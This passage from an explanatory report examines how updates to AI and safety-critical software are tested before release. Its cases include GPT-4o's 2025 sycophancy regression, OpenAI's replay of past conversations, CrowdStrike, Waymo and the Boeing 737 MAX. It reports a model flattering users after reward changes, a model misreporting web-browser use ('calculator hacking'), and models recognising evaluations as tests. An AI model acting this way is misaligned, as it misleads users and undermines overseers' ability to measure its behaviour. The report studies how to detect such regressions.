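But the company already knew how version 1 had done on these patients, and that knowledge can unintentionally influence the design of the next version. Results can also change a great deal with new patients. Version 1 detected 67% of cases in tests during its development but only 41% in this group, partly because the group includes lower-quality scans. It detected 55% on the better scans. A gain of three patients is small compared with these differences, and the researchers acknowledge that the study is not an independent validation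 on new patients.

### What a ten-point margin permits

The change plan required version 2 to be non-inferior to version 1, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin. The researchers calculated the difference between the versions with a 95% confidence interval, and version 2 would pass if the interval excluded a loss as large as the margin. Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 percentage points higher (interval −1.2 to +9.1), and its specificity was 1.4 points higher (−0.5 to +3.7). Version 2 passed with the agreed margin of 10 points for both measures, and would also have passed with a margin of 2 points.

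The wide margin made no difference this time, but it could let a much worse version pass later. A fall in sensitivity from 41% to just over 31% would be within the margin, although the program would miss nearly a quarter of the patients it now detects.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the margin comes from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity, that was 31.0%, 10 points below the measured 41.0%. This is a poor way to choose a margin, because a first study with fewer patients would give a wider interval and so allow the company a larger loss in every later update. For specificity, the lower end was only about 5 points below the measured value, but the plan allowed 10 points there too. It would be better to base the margin on the harm to patients from a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary biopsy.

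As a second safeguard, the plan requires sensitivity significantly above 30% and specificity significantly above 80%. To meet the sensitivity requirement with 83 patients at the usual 5% significance level, a version would have to detect about 33 of them, or 40%. With this group of patients, the fixed minimum is therefore much stricter than the margin.

### Bio-creep

Without a fixed minimum for sensitivity, two updates could roughly halve the number of cases the program detects. If the company compared each version only with the last, a 10-point margin would let sensitivity fall from 41% to about 31% and then to about 21%, even though each version passed its test. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before.

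Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the effects of different approval rules. Under most of these rules, a new version could be at most 5 percentage points worse on either sensitivity or specificity, and had to be better on at least one of them. The rules differed in which earlier versions the new one had to be compared with.

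In one simulation, every proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the developer alternated which measure got worse. Each proposal looked like a reasonable trade-off, but approving two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version; specificity was almost the same.

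| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

The rule that compared each update only with the previous version led to bio-creep in the first simulation, where it approved about nine updates. The rule that compared only with the original prevented bio-creep there but did badly in the second simulation. Once the system had improved well beyond the original, this rule let later versions lose most of the gain, and it approved over 40 updates as performance rose and fell. Only the last rule did well in both simulations.

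Under that rule, a new version must pass a comparison with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and is rejected as soon as it fails one. The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period of time. This caution slows down good updates. When every proposed version was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged over the whole simulation was 75.3% with this rule and 77.1% with comparison to the last version, though both ended at the same level.

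The protection depends on conditions staying fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, the strictest rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original version would have had 77%. A version that looked better on recent patients was often worse on the next ones. The researchers suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

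*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) tries another approach for changing conditions. The system may decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, and the approval method uses recent results to adjust how readily it accepts updates. When performance often drops, it approves fewer updates and the system declines more cases. This assumes that conditions change gradually, that someone soon establishes the right answer for every case in a sample, and that declining is safe. A diagnostic program can leave a difficult scan to a radiologist, but if a truck's braking function declined to decide, the truck would have to slow down at once.

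The FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the latest one is simpler, and it would prevent the steady decline in the first simulation. But if the system has improved since the original version, these comparisons still allow it to get worse again. Suppose the warehouse's original version misses 20 people and a later one only 10. With 3 extra misses allowed in each comparison, the next four releases could miss 13, 16, 19 and 22. All four would pass both comparisons, although the last would miss more than twice as many people as the version that missed 10. The company can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best one it has approved so far.

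### The GPT-4o update

All these tests depend on measuring the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could be a safety concern for users with mental health problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

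OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

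The update did well in offline tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to get good feedback. The test could show that the training had worked without showing whether pleasing users was good for them.

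Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by hand, said the new version's behavior felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's checks before release also included no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, considered this the biggest mistake (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

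A paired test could have quantified the testers' impression. Suppose OpenAI had written 200 messages in which the user was mistaken or about to do something rash, and had run both versions on them. Each case where the old version objected and the new one agreed would have been a negative flip. Twenty negative flips and no positive ones would have been very strong evidence of a change for the worse, however much users liked the new version in general. Preparing such a test takes days, which is a good reason to delay a release when experienced testers are uneasy and can't yet say why.

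OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behavioral problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch. It committed to stopping a launch on testers' judgment alone if necessary, even when A/B results were good. It also said it would let volunteers try some versions before general release, announce even small updates, and describe their known limitations. The promise about testers deals most directly with what went wrong, but OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would stop a launch or who would decide. Without a limit set in advance,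 the next team with good A/B results and an uneasy tester would face much the same choice.

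## Testing the whole system with the change installed

A new model can beat the old one on recorded cases and still make the system less safe. Developers chose the threshold, the monitors and the backup to suit the old model, and they chose a computer that could run it fast enough. If they change only the model, those choices may no longer be right.

Suppose the warehouse trucks also have a monitor that slows them to walking pace when the model's score stays between 0.3 and 0.5. The company chose that range because the old model usually gave such scores to the people it missed. The new model misses fewer people, but its scores lie closer to 0 and 1, so a person it misses usually scores below 0.3. In 10,000 demands, the results might look like this:

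| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People the model misses | 10 | 6 |
| Missed people for whom the monitor slows the truck | 8 | 1 |
| People with no protection from either | 2 | 5 |

The new model misses 40% fewer people, but the number left unprotected rises from 2 to 5. A comparison of the two models alone would favor the new one. The company could fix the problem by adjusting the monitor, but only if somebody knew that the monitor depended on the model's scores.

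Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the complete system behaves correctly or fails safely. Information can lose detail or change meaning at each step as it passes from sensors through several pieces of software to the brakes.

### Tracing what depends on the changed part

The developer first lists everything that uses the changed part's output, then everything that uses those results, until the list reaches the brakes, a display or a record that people rely on. The developer also notes the assumptions built into each item about the data it receives. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing these assumptions down as a contract for each connection, covering such things as units, how quickly a result must arrive and how long it stays valid. They want developers to give the contracts version numbers and revise them along with the model.

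The list for a new braking model might begin like this:

| Part | What it assumes | Test to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Brake threshold | People score 0.5 or more | Count misses and false alarms at both ends of the permitted range |
| Monitor | Missed people usually score between 0.3 and 0.5 | Feed it the new model's misses and count how often it slows the truck |
| Scanner rule | The model leaves the scanner enough processor time | Measure the stopping distance with both running |
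| Event log | The score keeps its name and scale | Check that reviewers can find a known stop |

The scanner is easy to leave out because it receives no data from the model. But parts that share a processor, a power supply or a lens can still affect each other, so the list has to include shared hardware. It also has to include maintenance, which people may not think of as a software change. The National Academies committee lists maintenance among the changes developers should document. For example, a mechanic who remounts a camera at a different angle changes the model's input.

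Automated release software can do some of this work by recording which data and tests belong to each version and blocking any version that lacks a required result. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such tools and found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic use. An automatic block also enforces only the checks that somebody has listed, so it can't replace an engineer who knows how the trucks work.

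### Rerunning tests, injecting faults and measuring delays

The developer then reruns the tests for every part on the list, using the real part instead of a stand-in. Tracing saves time because tests of unconnected parts can wait. The list may be incomplete, though, so it makes sense to run all the tests occasionally.

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how the system responds. On a test truck, an engineer can cover the lens, delay the images by half a second, stop the model's program or load a damaged file of weights. She should write down the correct response beforehand, such as slowing to walking pace within one second, and try the same faults on the old version. The old model might have given a covered lens a score of 0.4, high enough for the monitor to slow the truck. If the new model gives it 0.02, the truck will carry on at full speed as if the aisle were empty.

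Timing needs its own test because a correct decision can arrive too late. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes, so an action can be out of date before the robot carries it out. Average times can hide occasional long delays. Suppose the truck's camera takes 10 images a second, and the new model needs 70 milliseconds for most of them but half a second for 1 in 1,000. The average is still about 70 milliseconds, but a long delay occurs roughly every 100 seconds. At 3 meters per second, the truck travels 1.5 meters during each one. The company should set a limit on the longest delay and measure it on the truck's own computer while that computer is hot and busy.

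Memory problems can take hours to appear. If the new software fails to release 1 megabyte of memory a minute and the truck's computer has 500 megabytes to spare, it will run out after 8 hours and 20 minutes. The fault would not show up in a short test, or in an eight-hour shift that ended with a restart. It would first appear when one driver left the truck running for the next.

### Replay, simulation and shadow running

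These tests check known weaknesses one at a time. To find unexpected ones, the developer can run the whole system under realistic conditions in three ways, each with different limitations.

Replay feeds recorded inputs to the new version. It is inexpensive and repeatable, and the company can include every past accident and near miss. But the recording shows what happened after the old version's decisions. If the new version would have braked a second earlier, the recorded images still show the truck rolling forward, and they don't show whether the person would have stepped back or the driver behind would have stopped in time. Replay is therefore reliable up to the first moment when the new version would have acted differently, which is often enough to find a bad decision but not its consequences.

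Simulation calculates those consequences, so the truck and the people around it can react to each other. It also lets the company test dangerous events without endangering anyone. The results depend on how well the simulator represents the world. A simulator set up for a dry floor will underestimate stopping distances on a wet one. The National Academies committee calls the mismatch between simulated training data and real conditions sim-to-real shift, and a similar mismatch can mislead testers.

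Some simulators are themselves models trained on recorded data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that these can produce convincing images while getting cause and effect or the physics wrong. It argues that such a simulator's value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test and how well it covers the conditions of use. If the warehouse company trained its simulator and its braking model on the same footage, and that footage contained nobody on a ladder, the test would probably not reveal that the model fails to detect people on ladders. The company can check a simulator by recreating real stops in it and comparing the stopping distances.

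In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs on a working truck while the old version controls the brakes. This tests the new version on today's clothing, lighting and dirt, including things nobody thought to record or simulate. If the two versions disagree on 8 of every 5,000 demands, as in the earlier comparison, the fleet will produce one or two disagreements a day, which a reviewer can easily examine. But when both versions miss a person, they don't disagree, so the reviewer also needs to sample footage where they agreed. And because the new version never acts, shadow running, like replay, can't show what its decisions would have led to.

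Shadow running also carries a small risk, because two models on one computer may slow each other down, which could delay the version that is protecting people. The company can fit a second computer or send the images to a server, but a test on a server won't show whether the new model runs fast enough on the truck.

The table shows how the three methods would deal with some possible faults in a new braking version.

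| Fault | Replay | Simulation | Shadow running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses people on ladders | Finds it if the recordings include ladders | Finds it if the simulator includes realistic ladders | Finds it if someone uses a ladder during the trial |
| Responds late when the computer is hot | Finds it only on a hot truck computer | Usually misses it | Finds it on a truck with the same computer |
| Brakes so hard that loads fall off | Misses it | Finds it if the physics is right | Misses it |
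| Makes drivers careless because it brakes so well | Misses it | Finds it only if someone has modeled the drivers' response | Misses it |

The company can test hard braking with loaded trucks and dummies in a closed aisle. Drivers may take weeks to become careless, so the company may not discover that problem until they are using the new version. This is one reason to release it to a few trucks first.

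### Rerunning past conversations through a new model

AI laboratories have an unusually large stock of recorded inputs because users have millions of conversations with their models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses these conversations to test new models. The researchers remove identifying details from a past conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, but in this report's terms it is mainly replay, because the user's words stay fixed and the test ends after one reply.

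Replay lets OpenAI forecast how often each kind of misbehavior will occur and compare the forecast with real use after release. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. In 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

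Replay predicted the actual rates for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, less well. Overall, it did about as well as a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. It came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate was steadier. It is still useful for testing an update, since testers most need to detect large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a single forecast deserves limited trust.

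Williams and colleagues did not make the GPT-5.4 forecasts entirely in advance either. They improved their method after the release, but finalized the new forecasts before looking at the results. They later corrected an error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. After the correction, replay led in predicting rates of forbidden content in 6 of the 9 categories, down from 8.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test setup and the live service. With an accurate setup, their largest error for any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. Even a test with real conversations can therefore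 produce a badly wrong estimate if the software around the model differs from that of the live service.

Replay also reduces the risk that a model will recognize a test and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked a model to pick out tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the examples from each traditional evaluation. It labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations.

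Agents are harder to test this way, because an unreleased agent that acts on live systems could do harm. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agent's tool responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

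Replay can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Replay also cannot show how people adapt, because the recordings do not contain the rewritten requests that attackers would try after a new classifier blocked their original ones. OpenAI's shorter account, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, describes the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attacks by testers.

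Outsiders cannot easily repeat these tests, because OpenAI and other laboratories usually cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. An outside evaluator could use the public chats to spot large differences between models, but probably not to certify a particular rate.

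### CrowdStrike's untested file

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers around the world, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update was for CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. CrowdStrike tests new releases of the sensor extensively, but between releases it also sends out small files of patterns for the sensor to look for. The faulty update was one of these files.

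CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the crash happened. In February 2024, the company added a new kind of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early files had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One pattern in the July file required a specific match in that field. The sensor tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist, and because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

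Several checks failed to catch the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases for the new kind of pattern used a wildcard in the last field. A separate program checked the July file against the same definition that wrongly specified 21 values, so the file passed. Nobody had tested whether that definition was correct for the sensor. Several earlier files also had wildcards in the last field, so they worked on customers' computers and gave the company no warning.

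CrowdStrike emphasizes that these files are configuration data and not code, and that distinction affected how the company tested them. But a file that changes what the sensor does can crash a computer whether it is data or code. Microsoft's certification process tests each sensor release with the latest pattern files available at the time. When CrowdStrike later sends out a new file, customers run a combination of sensor and files that did not exist during certification.

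The easiest test would have been to load the July file into a real sensor on a Windows machine and generate the kind of activity it was meant to inspect. The sensor would have crashed at the first such event. This would probably have taken minutes of machine time and delayed the update by about as long. A delay can do harm when the file protects against a new attack, but a few minutes' delay would have done little harm compared with the outage. A test with a specific value in each of the 21 fields would have found the fault in February. CrowdStrike has since added such tests for every field and now tests each new pattern before release.

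### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 self-driving vehicles because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The vehicles would stop or slow for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drive on too soon. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the behavior "only manifested" with the software release dated August 20, 2025 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

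The faulty decision came from an existing rule that required Waymo's vehicles to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions may well have been better on average, but they sometimes triggered the existing rule at the wrong time. The software would determine that a waiting Waymo vehicle was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the vehicle would drive on to clear the way.

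Waymo released the software widely in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, and engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in all the vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knows of 12 citations from the fault and reports no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Both counts can be correct, since Waymo's covers only citations it has linked to this fault.

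Replaying recorded school-bus stops would probably have caught the problem. In those recordings, the old software waits while the stop arm is out, so the scene remains valid until the new version would move off, which is the error. If the fault occurred in 1 stop out of 100, replaying 300 independent stops would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a company with a large archive, this would take little computing, and most of the work would be finding and labeling the stops. Waymo's filing does not describe its tests of the August release, so it is unclear whether the company ran such a test and missed the fault.

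Replaying ordinary traffic at random would have been much less efficient. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the regulator's estimate that the vehicles were driving about 2 million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per million miles. Tracing would have narrowed the search, because the priority-vehicle rule uses the predictions that the release changed. Shadow running during the summer holidays would have encountered few school buses.

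### The Airbus A320's flight-control software

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched nose-down while cruising at 35,000 feet. The movement lasted about four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost only 100 feet, as FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports, but 4 flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries.

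Airbus investigated the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a software safety specialist reports that Airbus found a recent software release vulnerable to single event upsets. In these events, a particle of radiation changes a value in a computer's memory, typically by turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. According to AeroMorning, Airbus found the weakness in the ELAC B type when it ran software version L104. The same computer was not affected when it ran earlier software.

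EASA has described the problem as a susceptibility that a software update introduced. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor" in what happened on the JetBlue flight, and the US investigation was still open when Daniels wrote. The directive warns that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevator far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

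EASA's emergency order of November 28 required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, generally by restoring the older software version, L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. Restoring the software took a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed new hardware.

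Engineers have known about this danger for a long time. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post on a system safety mailing list, describes standard protections, such as storing three copies of important data so the computer can detect and repair a damaged one. It also notes that American and European regulators have long required aircraft systems to guard against these events.

Fault injection on the actual computer is the test most likely to catch such a weakness. Engineers change values in the computer's memory while it runs the new software and check whether it detects the error and keeps its commands safe. They then repeat the test with the old software, since a fault that only the new version mishandles is a regression. Ordinary flight tests and replay would probably miss the weakness, because the computer's memory would usually be intact.

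Testing every possible change would be slow. A computer with just 1 megabyte of memory has about 8.4 million bits, and changing one each second would take 97 days. Testing a random sample of 3,000 would take 50 minutes, but even if all of them were harmless, about 1 bit in 1,000, or over 8,000 bits, could plausibly still be dangerous. It would be better to start with the values that directly control the elevator, then sample the rest. Engineers can also expose the computer to a particle beam, which is more realistic but requires time at a specialized facility.

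The targeted test would probably take days or weeks of laboratory work for each release, and longer if the fleet uses several kinds of computer. That is more work than the test CrowdStrike didn't run, but far less than urgent work on some 6,000 aircraft.

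## Telling operators before a change takes effect

People who work with an automated system learn where it tends to fail and pay more attention there. In a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, one respondent trusted AI assessments of easy cases fairly well but trusted them less when the breast tissue was harder to assess. If an update made the AI less reliable on easy cases than on hard ones, that radiologist would keep checking the wrong scans most carefully until someone explained the change or enough mistakes were found.

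The warehouse comparison of two braking versions gives a rough estimate of how many collisions a notice could prevent. The new version missed no more people than the old one, but it would cause about 2.1 collisions instead of 0.5 because drivers did not expect it to miss people on ladders. If a notice made every driver as careful around ladders as around wire shelving, the new version would also cause about 0.5 collisions. If only half the drivers became that careful, it would cause about 1.3.

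Drivers could not easily learn this from experience. At the usual miss rate, one truck misses one person every 200 working days, so most of what a driver knows about misses comes from colleagues. Operators of a more reliable system take longer to discover a new weakness themselves, so they depend more on being told about it.

### Experiments with updated systems

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how people cope when an update changes where an AI system fails. Online workers played a game with an AI assistant called Marvin, which labeled objects as defective or not. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have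 the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Accepting every answer would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers updated Marvin to be right 85% of the time. For one group, it went on making some of its old mistakes but no new ones. For another, it began to mislabel objects it had previously labeled correctly. Workers in that group did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, while the update without new errors improved results.

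The payments explain why. Suppose a worker has learned Marvin's pattern perfectly and sees 100 objects. She accepts the 80 correct answers and earns $3.20. Now suppose that after the update Marvin makes only 15 mistakes, but all of them fall among the 80 answers she would accept. If she keeps to her old rule, she earns $2.60 from the 65 correct answers and loses $2.40 on the other 15, leaving 20 cents.

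The workers in the experiment began to adjust once they noticed their losses, but a truck driver would probably take longer because she gets far less feedback. Marvin made a mistake on about one object in five or six, and the game reported the result every time. On the other hand, the driver can see the person in front of her, whereas the workers had no way to judge the objects themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it would be in a warehouse.

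Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces new errors. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, then on 5,000, and calculated a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For one pair of models that predicted deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%. A monthly update would rarely increase the data this much, so its score should usually be higher. Even a high score is little reassurance, since the two braking versions score 99.9% despite the four negative flips.

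In a later study of a related situation, *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in Civil War photographs using facial recognition. The software switched at random between a 2017 model and a much better 2021 model. When participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous photograph, they were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They found 62.6% of the available matches with the new model and 56.1% with the old one, and wrongly accepted about as many photographs with either. Each person worked on only eight searches, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of months of practice.

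The researchers then followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website for two weeks. These users knew that a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one, but nobody had told them how the models differed. They came up with conflicting explanations: some thought the old model gave more weight to hats, and one thought the new model was faster, although both took the same time. Operators who are told only "we have updated the model" have to guess in the same way.

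Bad surprises can also make people rely too little on a system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After the AI had been confidently wrong several times, they needed about 25 more examples before their judgments began to improve, and they continued to bet less than before. Likewise, after one unexplained failure, a driver might disregard the function even where it still works well.

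### Update opacity

An operator may notice that a system has changed without knowing why. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity. It occurs when even experts cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may be better, but the update alone does not prove it.

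People also change their advice, as Hatherley acknowledges, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reasons. He replies that a doctor can ask a colleague to explain, and that one model can affect millions of decisions. He considers three remedies specific to updates.

One option is an explanation that compares two actual cases, answering a question such as "Why did the old version diagnose pneumonia in March, and the new one heart failure in May?" Most existing tools explain only the current version. A tool that compared two versions would still have to approximate their reasoning, and a plausible but wrong explanation could make a doctor too confident. The comparison would also give a busy doctor more to read.

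Showing operators what the versions do avoids some of these problems. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simple game-playing agent over five rounds. After each round, most participants watched the old and updated agents side by side and chose which to keep. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people chose correctly 42.0% of the time if they watched both agents play the board on which they had just made corrections, and 72.7% of the time if they watched a board on which the agents' scores differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to test it.

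The participants were not professionals, and the game was far simpler than a warehouse. Still, the method suits a braking update. The company could show drivers two short clips of a truck approaching a dummy on a ladder, one where the old version stops the truck and one where the new version does not. It should add that the clips show where the new version compares worst with the old one, or drivers may conclude that the new version is bad at everything.

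Hatherley's second remedy is an "update card", which would report changes in a model's performance, training data and known weaknesses. He doubts that developers could keep the cards current if they updated a system every other day, and notes that a card describes general differences without explaining the reasoning behind a particular output. This is a serious limitation for the doctor with two conflicting diagnoses, but less so for a truck driver, who needs to know that the function now misses people on ladders and doesn't need to know why. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) supports giving people this kind of information. In studies with 225 people, describing how a model performed on particular groups of cases helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

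The third remedy is to limit the new errors that an update introduces. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) add a training penalty for mistakes that the earlier version did not make. Greater compatibility with the earlier version generally lowers accuracy somewhat, although in their experiments compatibility could rise considerably before the loss became large. Hatherley adds that nobody can calculate a reliable compatibility score where experts disagree about the right answer, as they do with sepsis. Because operators know different things about a system, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes fitting updates to individual users, but each driver's braking model would then need its own safety test.

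Hatherley concludes that, until better remedies exist, developers of high-stakes systems should often prefer models simple enough for people to understand. That may be practical for a program that uses a few lab results, but it is much harder for one that interprets camera images. For image-based systems, the best available approach is probably to avoid new errors where possible and tell operators plainly about the rest.

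### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that pilots had not been told about before the first crash. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

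Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, according to the September 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The original design was for high speeds. It activated only when the plane had both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A false reading from a single angle sensor could then trigger it, and it could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

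In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Some FAA staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but the group that decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had a financial reason to keep that training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

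On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. Indonesia's accident investigators found in 2019 that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond. They identified other causes, including a maintenance error and MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency order describing the symptoms and directing pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The order did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later. Four months after that, MCAS activated on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabilizer by hand at the speed they were flying. The order had not given pilots practice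 in using the procedure under those conditions, and the software could still act on data from one bad sensor.

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 on conditions that dealt with both problems. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Airlines also had to revise their checklists, and pilots had to complete new training, including time in a full flight simulator. The lesson for other safety systems is that a developer must repair a dangerous function even if operators know about it, and that whoever decides how much training operators need should not be someone who saves money by keeping it short.

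### What manufacturers must tell people

Medical regulators expect manufacturers to tell users about updates. According to the FDA's webinar, the agency held a workshop in 2021 on what patients and clinicians need to know about AI devices, and commenters on its draft guidance for change plans asked for more detail about labeling. The final guidance recommends telling users that a device has an authorized change plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. It also recommends that manufacturers update the labeling after a change and inform users, for example through new instructions or a version history.

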